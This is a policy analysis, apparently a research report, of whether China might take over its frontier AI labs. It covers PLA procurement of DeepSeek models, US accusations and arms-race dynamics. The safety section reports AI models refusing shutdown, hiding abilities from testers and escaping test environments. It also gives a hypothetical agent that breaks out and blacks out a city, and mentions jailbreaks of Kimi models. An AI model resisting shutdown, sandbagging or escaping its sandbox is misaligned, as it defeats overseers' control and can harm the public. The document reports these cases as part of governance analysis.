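| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Companies that report no state ownership made up 72% of the repeat winners and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. But state enterprises received about 63% of the money. The study relied on self-reported data, so some of the apparently private companies almost certainly have indirect ties to the state. It excludes classified contracts, where the split could be quite different.

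Private suppliers sell the PLA hardware as well as software. Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016 by a former state aircraft designer, sold the PLA Rocket Force the TB-001, a combat drone that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. The sale is one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete military system, although two provincial-level governments have invested in Tengden.

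The study contains little about the frontier labs. Among private companies, iFlytek Digital, which is close to the speech-technology firm iFlytek, won the most contracts, with 20. Other private suppliers that the researchers describe make drones, mapping software or combat simulators. The notices that list a price total only $535.5 million over two years, about a thirtieth of what DeepSeek raised in its second funding round. A leading lab has little commercial reason to bid for a $170,000 contract, so smaller companies can adapt its models and sell the result.

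### DeepSeek and Qwen in military documents

The PLA's requests for proposals reveal more about which models it wants. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024 for systems used in command, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an article from April 2026, give more recent examples that name DeepSeek:

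- In March 2025 a unit in Anhui wanted a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek and other large models, with functions for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".
- In August 2025 another unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images.
- Other requests called for DeepSeek models to help command groups of unmanned vehicles and to support propaganda and "psychological attack".

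In May 2025 a PLA laboratory also requested 16 Nvidia H100 chips for research with "DeepSeek-70B" and Alibaba's "Qwen-32B". The sizes in both names match those of open-weight models. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model was a version of Llama, a model from the American company Meta.

DeepSeek appears far more often than Alibaba in the military procurement requests that journalists have found. Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records for an article that The Jerusalem Post carried in October 2025. A dozen PLA tenders from that year indicated the use of DeepSeek models, and only one referred to Alibaba's Qwen. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of relevant notices over six months, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day.

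Private companies won most of the contracts for these DeepSeek-based tools. One major supplier is 100 Trust, a wholly private company in Shanxi that may work on classified projects. Its military contracts are for AI hardware, which it builds mainly around Huawei chips. The PLA can therefore buy a working system, including secret parts, from a company that doesn't need DeepSeek's help.

Tenders and patents show only what a military unit wanted or what someone claims to have invented. Beihang University, for example, has filed a patent for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to deal with small aircraft. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, but Reuters could not verify this.

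In February 2025, only weeks after DeepSeek released R1, the state arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle that can drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. One would expect such quick adoption if Norinco had simply downloaded a model, though DeepSeek could still have helped.

Military use of a model, even when confirmed, does not show that the model's maker cooperated. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged that the PLA and the defence industry had "very likely" built intelligence tools with models from Meta and OpenAI, as well as from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba. Such use does not show that DeepSeek works for the PLA, any more than it shows that Meta does.

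### What American officials claim

In June 2025 a senior US State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. Capital Brief's *US accuses DeepSeek of aiding China's military, evading export controls* quotes the official as saying this support went "above and beyond open-source access" to the company's models. According to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, the official also cited more than 150 references to DeepSeek in procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry, and said the company had provided technology services to PLA research institutions.

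Such services would be real cooperation. But Reuters could not verify the procurement data, and some of the 150 references may be requests for systems that run DeepSeek's public models. The State Department repeated the general accusation that October. DeepSeek and China's defence ministry did not answer Reuters's questions about military use, and Alibaba did not answer its questions about military use of Qwen.

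Washington has been slow to act on the accusation. An interagency committee approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025, but by June 2026 the government was holding back the listing to avoid angering Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026). In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security made public an order to remove DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies. The department's concerns included DeepSeek's servers in China and Chinese authorities' possible access to American data, according to KSAT's *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026), and these would apply even if DeepSeek did no work for the PLA.

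Beijing has responded mainly by accusing Washington of abusing the concept of national security. Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian made that accusation in June when a reporter asked about the planned listing, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). In October the commerce ministry called the Homeland Security order discriminatory and urged Washington to use the two countries' new AI dialogue, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). Neither reply addresses the claim that DeepSeek provided services to PLA institutes.

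The Pentagon's separate list of "Chinese military companies" is weaker evidence. The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu in June 2026, citing their affiliation with the industry ministry, MIIT. A company can be listed on that basis without any direct relationship with the military, according to Mint's *Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are now US-designated military companies in a blacklist*. Both companies rejected the label (Liu, 2026, *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*). Alibaba had already objected to an earlier version of the list, which the Pentagon withdrew. A spokesman said the company was not "part of any military-civil fusion strategy" (Free Malaysia Today, 2026, *US adds Alibaba and others to list of firms*).

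The Cairo Review concluded in June 2026 that there was "no evidence" of deep involvement by Chinese AI labs in the military-industrial complex. It contrasted them with Anthropic, which has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service. "No evidence" is too strong, because the State Department official's account is evidence, even if outsiders can't check it. But the public documents only show the PLA seeking and using the labs' models, mostly through other companies. They don't show a leading lab building a system for the PLA.

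### Whether access is enough

The military argument for a takeover is strongest where secrecy matters. The American military can also use a public model, and its researchers can look for the model's weaknesses before a war. Some Chinese military analysts already worry that open models could expose code or make tampering easier. A model that was very good at finding software flaws would lose much of its value if the United States had it too, because American defenders could find and repair the same flaws.

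The PLA would also want to be sure it could rely on a model for years. A planning system built around DeepSeek's models would need updates and repairs long after the first contract, and by then DeepSeek might have stopped publishing its weights or gone out of business.

Contracts and open weights resolve most of these concerns. PLA institutes can train a public model further on secret data to get a military version that nobody else has. They can keep using downloaded weights whatever happens to the lab, and cleared contractors can maintain the system.

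Many military uses don't need the newest model. Researchers at a PLA artillery academy considered DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles, and others complained of unstable results. State ownership of DeepSeek would not fix these problems. It would also work against one purpose of military-civil fusion, to expose the state's defence companies to private competition.

This reply is much weaker if a lab has an exceptional model that it doesn't release. The PLA can't download such a model and might need its developers' help to adapt it.

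### If a lab refused

Suppose DeepSeek trained a model of this kind and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined to adapt it for the PLA. The Cairo Review's first condition for harsher measures is a similar case, in which a lab becomes strategically indispensable but resists state guidance, especially on military or security matters.

Officials would still have options short of taking ownership. They could delay DeepSeek's stock market listing, or demand a copy of the weights under the intelligence law and give it to a PLA institute. They could also press Liang to hand control to someone more cooperative. Jack Ma gave up control of Ant Group in 2023, after two years of regulatory pressure. A takeover would make sense mainly if the PLA needed the team's continuing work and no acceptable private owner could deliver it.

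An open refusal is also unlikely. Anthropic could defend its limits on military use in a public dispute with the Pentagon, but a Chinese founder who tried this would risk his company and perhaps his freedom. He would be more likely to agree and then assign his weaker engineers to the job. Beijing might respond by putting cleared staff and a military project manager inside the lab, which would be level 4.

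### A war over Taiwan

War could lead to a takeover even if the PLA had been satisfied with its contracts in peacetime. The Cairo Review treats an acute crisis around Taiwan, or a military confrontation with the United States, as a separate condition for harsher measures. War would also weaken many of Beijing's reasons for restraint. Sanctions would probably drive away foreign customers, Moonshot could lose its rented computers abroad, and researchers might accept orders they would otherwise resent.

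The mobilization law's emergency procedure could make the legal steps very quick, but putting the assets to use would take longer. The times in the table are rough estimates that assume the lab's staff cooperate.

| What the state takes | How soon the PLA could use it | What would happen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of a finished model | Minutes to copy, weeks to install and test | The PLA could keep its copy |
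| Servers in a Chinese data centre | Days for simple work, weeks for secret work | The owner would get them back after a requisition, but not after an expropriation |
| Engineers | Days | They would return to their employer |
| A lab's capacity to train a new model | Months | The lab might recover its computers but not the new model |

A war of a few weeks would leave no time to train a new frontier model, so the PLA would mostly use existing models. It would have more reason to copy models and take over servers than to reorganise a lab. In a blockade or a war that lasted a year, the PLA might want new models to counter American ones, and it would compete with companies for chips that China could no longer import.

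Beijing could also arrange military access before an emergency. The PLA already uses civilian ferries to carry vehicles in landing exercises, and the ships then return to commercial service. It could make similar arrangements with AI companies by reserving server capacity, giving some of their staff security clearances and practising the handover. These arrangements would be level 3 or 4 and would reduce the need to seize a lab in an emergency.

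A wartime order that put a whole lab under official command would count as formal absorption from the first day, even if everyone expected the order to be temporary.

Governments sometimes return companies they took over in wartime. The US government took control of private railways in December 1917 and returned them in March 1920, 16 months after the fighting ended. A Chinese founder would have less legal protection than the railway owners did. If the war had convinced China's leaders that frontier models were weapons, they might keep his lab and offer him compensation.

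## How a US government AGI project could change Beijing's choice

Beijing might also take over its labs in peacetime if Washington did the same with American ones. The argument for this has five steps:

1. Washington centralises its work on AGI.
2. Beijing finds out.
3. Chinese leaders conclude that the United States is trying to gain a decisive advantage.
4. They judge their private labs too slow to keep up, or too leaky to keep secrets.
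5. They consolidate the labs.

The argument fails if any step fails. As an illustration, if each step had a 70% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have a 17% chance. Beijing could still absorb labs for other reasons. At the last step, it could also stop at level 4, short of formal absorption.

### What the theory of arms races adds

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) treat the choice as a game between two countries, each of which can race to AGI or hold back. They start from the payoffs that supporters of racing assume, then lower some of them because a race makes accidents and war more likely and because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. The table gives China's payoffs, and only their order matters.

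| What the two countries do | China's payoff, according to supporters of racing | China's payoff, revised |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Only China races | 4 | 3 |
| Only the United States races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |

Under the first set of payoffs, China should race whatever Washington does, so an American project wouldn't change its choice. Under the revised set, China gains nothing by racing alone but still loses by staying out of a race that Washington has begun. A government that saw the choice this way could wait until Washington started a project, and would then have a reason to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that if a country starts racing because it expects a race, it may cause one.

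The game models how fast a country develops AI, though, not who owns the labs. Beijing could race by giving private companies more chips and money. The theory therefore helps explain why Chinese leaders might feel they had to hurry, but gives little support to the claim that they would formally absorb the labs.

### What Washington has done so far

The most direct American proposal for a state AGI project came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this passage as a sign of how Washington had come to think about AI. Even this proposal relied on long-term contracts with private companies. Two years later, no such programme is publicly known to exist.

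The table places the American steps on the same scale as the Chinese ones.

| Date | Step | Level of control |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The commission proposes an AGI programme | None; 4 if Congress adopted it |
| Early 2026 | The Pentagon objects to Anthropic's limits on military use | 2 |
| June 2026 | An order creates voluntary government access to models before release | 3, in a voluntary form |
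| June 2026 | Officials temporarily restrict access to Fable 5 | 3 |
| June 2026 | Trump shows interest in public stakes in the labs | None; 2 if the stakes were small |
| September 2026 | AI companies sign an accord on internal controls | 1 at most |
| October 2026 | Trump creates the Super Intelligence Force | 1 |

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over the company's refusal to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review describes it as a fight over who decides which military uses are acceptable.

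If a lab agrees, the June order gives the government 30 days to test its new models under classified conditions before release. The order rejects compulsory licensing. But several AI executives reportedly believe officials now expect early access, so labs may find it harder to refuse than the order implies.

Both Anthropic and the US government limited access to Anthropic's models that month. Anthropic had offered Mythos only to selected partners. The government then restricted Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, because it believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the problem was minor. According to The Cairo Review, cloud companies, intelligence agencies and the White House appear to have improvised the decision between them. A government with a central AGI project would presumably have had a procedure for making such decisions.

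Trump's interest in equity stakes is harder to judge. His administration had already acted on the idea by taking a stake in the chipmaker Intel. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn also mentioned "potential nationalization" in connection with artificial superintelligence, but that is far from a decision to nationalize.

The September accord leaves most of the work to the companies. They agreed to monitor their models' abilities, set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports. An independent committee is supposed to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. Trump called the accord morally binding, but a moral commitment doesn't give officials legal power over a lab.

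Despite its name, the Super Intelligence Force is not a research laboratory, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* explains. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which puts the report in February 2027. Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its other leaders include the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Its charter asks for ways to strengthen the federal response to incidents under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. By mid-October it had told labs to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

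Washington has therefore reached level 3 in places, but nothing on the public record amounts to a state AGI project, which is the first step of the argument. The Cairo Review predicts that the US labs will stay private and become more like defence contractors, partly because a takeover would raise difficult questions about compensation and the constitution.

### Whether Beijing would find out

A large American project would be hard to hide. It would need money from Congress and huge data centres, and hundreds of researchers would suddenly stop publishing. A smaller project inside a company that already does classified work might escape notice for longer.

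Knowing about a project may not be enough to provoke a response on the same scale. Soviet spies reported on the original Manhattan Project during the Second World War, and Stalin approved a modest atomic programme. He did not create a special committee with sweeping powers to build a bomb until August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. Moscow was fighting for survival until that year, which also contributed to the delay. Still, the precedent suggests that a demonstration of American AGI would influence Beijing more than a reorganisation of American labs.

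The Cairo Review lists conditions for a state takeover of China's AI labs. Perhaps the most important, it says, is evidence that American or allied labs had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms whose incentives did not match the state's. An American company could cross that threshold without any government project.

### How Chinese officials and scholars read the American steps

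The strongest evidence for the third step is second-hand. According to The Cairo Review, unnamed Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic's engineers at the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override national security. The Cairo Review also cites reports from June that the agency was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. If those reports are true, Beijing has a concrete reason to regard at least one private American lab as part of the security state.

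The article predicts that Chinese leaders will treat the Fable 5 restriction as further evidence that the labs belong to a national security system, rather than mainly as a dispute about safety.

Chinese officials' public comments have been narrower. The minister of state security warned that American models endanger Chinese infrastructure, and the foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September essay as fearmongering. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, the new source of friction was Washington's limit on renting chips, which two Chinese ministries opposed. Wu Xinbo, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University, told Global Times that Trump's basic approach to China had not changed. These comments concern hacking, containment and trade, and none describes an American attempt to reach AGI first and dominate China.

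Officials and state media had a reason to sound calm in a week when Xi was hosting Trump. Leaders may be more worried in private, and they would act on what they privately believe. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Karl Mueller argues that states may act on what they think a rival's AI can do, even if they are wrong. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. Calling a task force the Super Intelligence Force could add to the risk of misjudgment.

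Chinese leaders might also expect less from AGI than the argument assumes. James Fearon, in the same collection, argues that even a country with AGI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or build a perfect defence against them. If Beijing agrees, it would see losing the race as harmful but survivable, which weakens the case for emergency measures.

### Too slow or too leaky

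If a US government project moved the best American models to guarded sites and stopped their public release, Chinese labs could find it harder to keep up. They would have fewer of the American outputs they now train on and would know less about which methods worked. Beijing might then decide that the country needed one large effort of its own, but taking over the labs would not restore access to American models or produce more chips.

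While Chinese labs trail, leaks from them matter less because they have few secrets that an American project would want. Secrecy would matter much more if one of them made an advance that Washington lacked.

Fear of attack is a better reason to put the labs under state protection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect countries in a race to consider sabotage, cyberattacks and even missile strikes on a rival's data centres. Mueller lists the usual defences, such as stronger buildings, concealment and backup systems. A start-up could hardly arrange these alone, especially if it rents its computers abroad. But the state could provide protected sites at level 4 while the founder still directed the research.

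### What Beijing could do instead

Beijing could copy an American policy without copying the organisation behind it. If Washington tested every new model before release, Chinese regulators could demand the same from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The commerce ministry's proposed export ban on AI hacking tools, which followed American labs' limits on such tools, may be an early example of this copying.

Beijing could also try to steal what the project produced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that experts generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means protection against a powerful state's most determined attacks. Even if Chinese spies stole a model's weights, Beijing would still need skilled people to run and improve it, and most of those people work in China's private labs. This gives Beijing a reason to work closely with the labs and some reason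 not to disrupt them. A government project would probably have better security than today's companies, so Beijing could rely less on theft just as the American lead became more worrying.

Some American writers favour deterrence, in which each side threatens to disable any project that gets too close to superintelligence. Beijing might prefer threatening an American project to building its own. Such threats would carry a serious risk of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that they could stop progress permanently, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let countries do the same work without giant data centres.

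### The talks with Washington

China's leaders have also shown interest in an agreement. In 2025 Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that would set rules for AI and might be based in Shanghai, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The United States had rejected attempts to regulate AI through international bodies, so the proposal also let Beijing present itself as the more cooperative power.

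The two governments have since begun talking directly. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. But Trump claimed a lead of at least a year and said, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would cover testing advanced models before release, keeping them under human control and reporting serious incidents directly. He did not say whether the channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). In Shenzhen nine days later, Xi called for coordination to keep AI always under human control. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, and Beijing was threatening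 countermeasures over the chip rule (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

A hotline would help most if an AI system caused damage and each government had to decide whether the other was responsible. It would do less to calm fears about an AGI project, because it wouldn't require either side to reveal what its best models can do. Verification is the main difficulty. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the RAND collection, point out that civilian and military AI often look the same, so inspectors would need access to commercial and military secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example with special hardware or watermarks.

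An agreement could increase Beijing's control over the labs. If China promised to test dangerous models before release, regulators would need the power to see those models and delay them (level 3). Ownership would add little, since a government can enforce a treaty on private companies.

### When Chinese control alarms Washington

Developments in China could also prompt a US government project. The Cairo Review lists a Chinese breakthrough, or signs that China had integrated frontier models into its military systems, among the events that might push Washington towards direct control. Many American analysts already describe China's private labs as nationalized in all but name. Even if Beijing moved researchers to a guarded site for purely domestic reasons, these analysts would probably see it as the start of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

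The commission's 2024 proposal called for a race when, Rendall and colleagues argue, China was not visibly racing to superintelligence. They still find no clear sign in China's public behaviour that it is, but warn that Beijing may feel compelled to race if Washington keeps insisting that a race is under way. By the time either government took over a lab, it might be impossible to tell which of them had started the race.

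### How to recognise a reaction

Timing alone is poor evidence that Beijing is responding to Washington. China's industry and finance ministries created the national AI fund two months after the commission published its proposal, but nearly all the fund's money came from the Big Fund's third phase, which dated from earlier in 2024. The five-year plan's language on dispatching computing power nationally can't be a response to the American order in June, because it appeared in March 2026.

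What Beijing chose to take over would be better evidence of its motives. If it were responding to an American AGI project, it would probably focus on the teams that train the strongest models, impose secrecy and provide much more computing power. A takeover that began with popular chatbots would suggest that officials were more worried about content. If it began with a lab that had run out of money, a rescue would be the simpler explanation.

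Official explanations would also help show whether Beijing was reacting to an American project, especially articles the Party writes for its own cadres. If those articles cited the project as the reason for new orders, and earlier drafts of the same policy had left the labs in private hands, the evidence for a reaction would be strong. Statements aimed at foreigners would be weaker evidence, because blaming Washington would be convenient whatever the real motive.

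## Safety and social stability as motives for tighter control

Beijing also has reasons to tighten control that don't depend on Washington. An AI system could escape human control, help someone carry out a cyber or biological attack, put millions of people out of work, or weaken the Party's hold on information and power. State ownership of the labs would reduce some of these dangers much more than others.

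Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges", according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. ChinaTalk noticed that this language resembled documents in which a new network of Chinese AI safety experts sought warning thresholds for systems that might threaten human existence. The national emergency plan, which the leadership had revised that February, already listed AI safety among the risks to prepare for.

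### Loss of control

TC260, the internet regulator's standards committee, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. In the first version, the committee said it could not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Version 2.0 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that experts from universities, research labs and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to Version 2.0.

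The newest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), also describes reported cases of models refusing to shut down, hiding their abilities from testers, and breaking out of test environments into real systems. The preface describes signs that AI is accelerating its own improvement and raises the question of whether its progress could escape human control. Experts working under the regulator had therefore taken up this claim, which official replies to American warnings had mostly not addressed. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

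None of the three frameworks is law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, said in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can still use version 3.0 as a yardstick when supervising companies. Guidelines on AI agents from May 2026 go further, calling on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and leaving final decisions to users. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to The Standard's version of the same Reuters report.

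These measures leave a large gap. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31, nine of which had results by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have tested more models privately. But SemiAnalysis also found that China's binding rules mainly cover applications, and that unusual capability alone doesn't oblige a developer to assess a model.

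State ownership would let officials stop a risky training run without having to persuade a founder. A state lab might also face less commercial pressure to release a model early, although it could face just as much pressure to catch up with the Americans. But state ownership would not solve the problem that nobody knows how to guarantee that a very capable model will obey. At level 3, a regulator with the power to inspect and halt training runs could provide most of the same protection as ownership.

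### Cyber and biological misuse

Ding and Anderson report that the security firm CrowdStrike found hackers using a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Moonshot began a review after researchers got its Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks, how is China*.

Officials have addressed both kinds of misuse. The minister of state security has focused on American hacking models, while version 2.0 of the framework added chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to its list of risks.

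The law is much less specific. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commit the state to monitoring AI risks and strengthening supervision, and raise the maximum fine for the most damaging security failures to 10 million yuan. But they don't require labs to test whether their models could help someone make a pathogen.

China's work on testing AI models seems to be at an early stage. In July 2026 the authorities were building a safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions data leaks and hallucinations, which are more ordinary concerns than biological weapons. In November the NDRC, the state planning agency, said it was speeding up new safety standards. China has a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, but *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety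 Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) says that in June 2025 it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself.

State custody could make a dangerous model harder to steal, since officials could keep its weights at a guarded site and choose who used it. Custody would have to begin before the model's release, because the state can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. But Beijing could also forbid the release and impose strict security rules without taking over the lab. Owning every Chinese lab also wouldn't stop attackers who use foreign models.

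### Mass unemployment

The State Council's employment plan for 2026 to 2030, released in June 2026, makes avoiding large-scale unemployment a "bottom line", the government's term for a limit that officials must not cross.

The State Council's October guidelines on AI and jobs set out 18 tasks. They encourage companies to warn workers as part of an "unemployment buffer period", in which employers would also help people retrain or find other work. Rai's *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses* (2026) reports that the guidelines also call for an assessment of AI projects that could significantly affect jobs in industries with market-access requirements. Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026) adds that officials are to monitor job losses and improve early warning.

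In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment*, the economist Cai Fang recommends better welfare and reform of household registration, neither of which involves the state owning an AI lab. Household registration ties many public services to a person's official home.

Unemployment is a weak reason to absorb the labs, though it is a strong reason to regulate how companies use AI. Most of the people who might lose their jobs don't work for the labs. If the state took over DeepSeek and slowed its work, a call centre could still replace its staff with a model from Alibaba or one it had already downloaded. Officials could protect jobs more directly by restricting layoffs, especially at state enterprises. If AI companies came to earn a large share of national income, officials might want the labs' profits to pay for welfare, but they could tax those profits without owning the labs.

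### A rival source of information or power

The Party has controlled AI content more firmly than any other AI risk. Article 4 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisional Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires services to uphold "socialist core values" and bans content that incites people to subvert the state. According to OhmyNews' South Korean commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, Framework 3.0 adds "cognitive warfare" (attempts to manipulate how people think) and threats to ideological security.

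Companion chatbots are a newer problem because they could shape the opinions of millions of lonely people in private conversations that censors of public posts would never see. Rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (Picozza, 2026) describes the December 2025 draft, which required a security assessment when a service launched, changed its technology significantly, or reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The draft also required companies to step in when users showed signs of addiction or extreme distress.

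Beijing can enforce such rules on private companies, as it already does by registering their models. A founder's personal power could be harder to contain. If ministries, banks and the armed forces came to depend on one lab's model, that lab's founder could gain more influence than any Chinese entrepreneur has had. No senior official appears to have publicly described an AI founder as a political threat, but Jack Ma's treatment shows the leadership reacts quickly when a businessman challenges it.

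Ownership addresses this fear most directly, because the Party could appoint and dismiss the lab's managers. Yet state companies can also become political bases. Zhou Yongkang, a former security chief jailed for life in 2015, drew part of his network from CNPC, the state oil company he had once run. Jiang Jiemin, another former head of CNPC, later led SASAC, the body that supervises central state enterprises, before he too went to prison. In such cases the Party protects itself mainly by removing people, which it can also do to private founders.

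### From danger to direct custody

The safety argument for a state takeover is that some technologies are too dangerous to leave under private control. China already applies this idea to nuclear power. State-controlled companies run its plants, and private investors can hold only minority stakes. If an AI model could shut down a power grid or help someone design a pathogen, China's leaders might want the same arrangement for AI labs. A private lab has commercial reasons to release a model early, its staff can leave for a rival, and inspectors may miss what its managers hide.

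But China also lets private companies make toxic and explosive chemicals under licence, so danger alone doesn't lead Beijing to insist on ownership. Nuclear plants are few and easy to guard, whereas thousands of businesses use chemicals in their own products, much as they use AI models. The comparison with nuclear power would be more convincing if one model were far more dangerous than the rest and had few ordinary uses.

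Beijing has so far preferred the licensing approach. Framework 3.0 makes companies mainly responsible for safety and combines their own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators, according to CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). China hasn't even proposed placing independent monitors inside the labs, a measure Anthropic has advocated.

A state owner would also take the blame for an accident. In July 2011 two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. The railway ministry ran the trains and regulated them, so it had no private company to blame, and public anger fell on the government. Beijing abolished the ministry in 2013 but kept the railways state-owned, which suggests that leaders will accept such blame if they value control enough.

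Private ownership doesn't fully protect officials from blame either. After chemicals exploded at a private warehouse in Tianjin in 2015, killing more than 160 people, courts convicted 25 officials as well as company managers. Officials who fear blame have a reason to avoid owning a lab, but also to supervise it strictly.

### A serious cyber incident at home

Suppose an agent from a private Chinese lab, while testing software for a customer, breaks out of the test environment, enters a power company's network and cuts off a city's electricity for six hours. Chinese officials already worry about this kind of event. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong of the CAC warned about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed a British government test environment in August, though it is not known to have attacked anyone.

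The closest precedent for how Beijing would respond to a blackout is its treatment of Didi, a ride-hailing company. In July 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) opened a cybersecurity review of Didi and two days later ordered app stores to remove its app. Officials from seven agencies then moved into its offices. The CAC fined the company about 8 billion yuan a year later, and the app returned in January 2023 with the founder still in charge of the company. That case was about data, and a blackout would probably bring a harsher response.

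The table sets out a likely order of events. The timings are rough guesses.

| When | Step | Level of control |
|---|---|---|
| First hours | The power company reports the attack, and investigators trace it to the agent | 1 |
| First day | The CAC summons the founder | 2 |
| First days | The CAC suspends the agent until officials approve its return | 3 |
| First weeks | Inspectors from several agencies enter the lab | 1 |
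| Following months | Regulators fine the lab, and prosecutors may charge its managers | 1 |
| Before the agent returns | The lab accepts resident inspectors and official approval of each new model | 3 |
| If officials still distrust the lab | The founder resigns under pressure, and shareholders choose an acceptable successor | 2 or 3 |
| If that fails | A state body buys control, or an order gives it command of staff, computing and releases | 5 |

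Officials would hear about the incident quickly, because operators of critical infrastructure have been required since November 2025 to report serious cyber incidents within an hour. The Emergency Response Law also lets governments requisition equipment during an emergency, so officials could briefly take over the lab's servers to stop the agent without absorbing the lab.

Absorption would begin only at the last step. Forcing the chief executive to resign comes close to that, but the lab would remain private if its shareholders kept control and the new chief executive directed the research.

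The insurer Anbang shows how such a takeover could happen. In February 2018 regulators put their own team in charge of the private company while its chairman faced prosecution. An industry rescue fund then injected about 61 billion yuan and became the main owner. The Insurance Law explicitly lets the regulator take over a troubled insurer, but neither the Cybersecurity Law nor the generative AI rules give the CAC a similar power over AI labs. A draft law giving regulators that power would therefore be an important warning sign.

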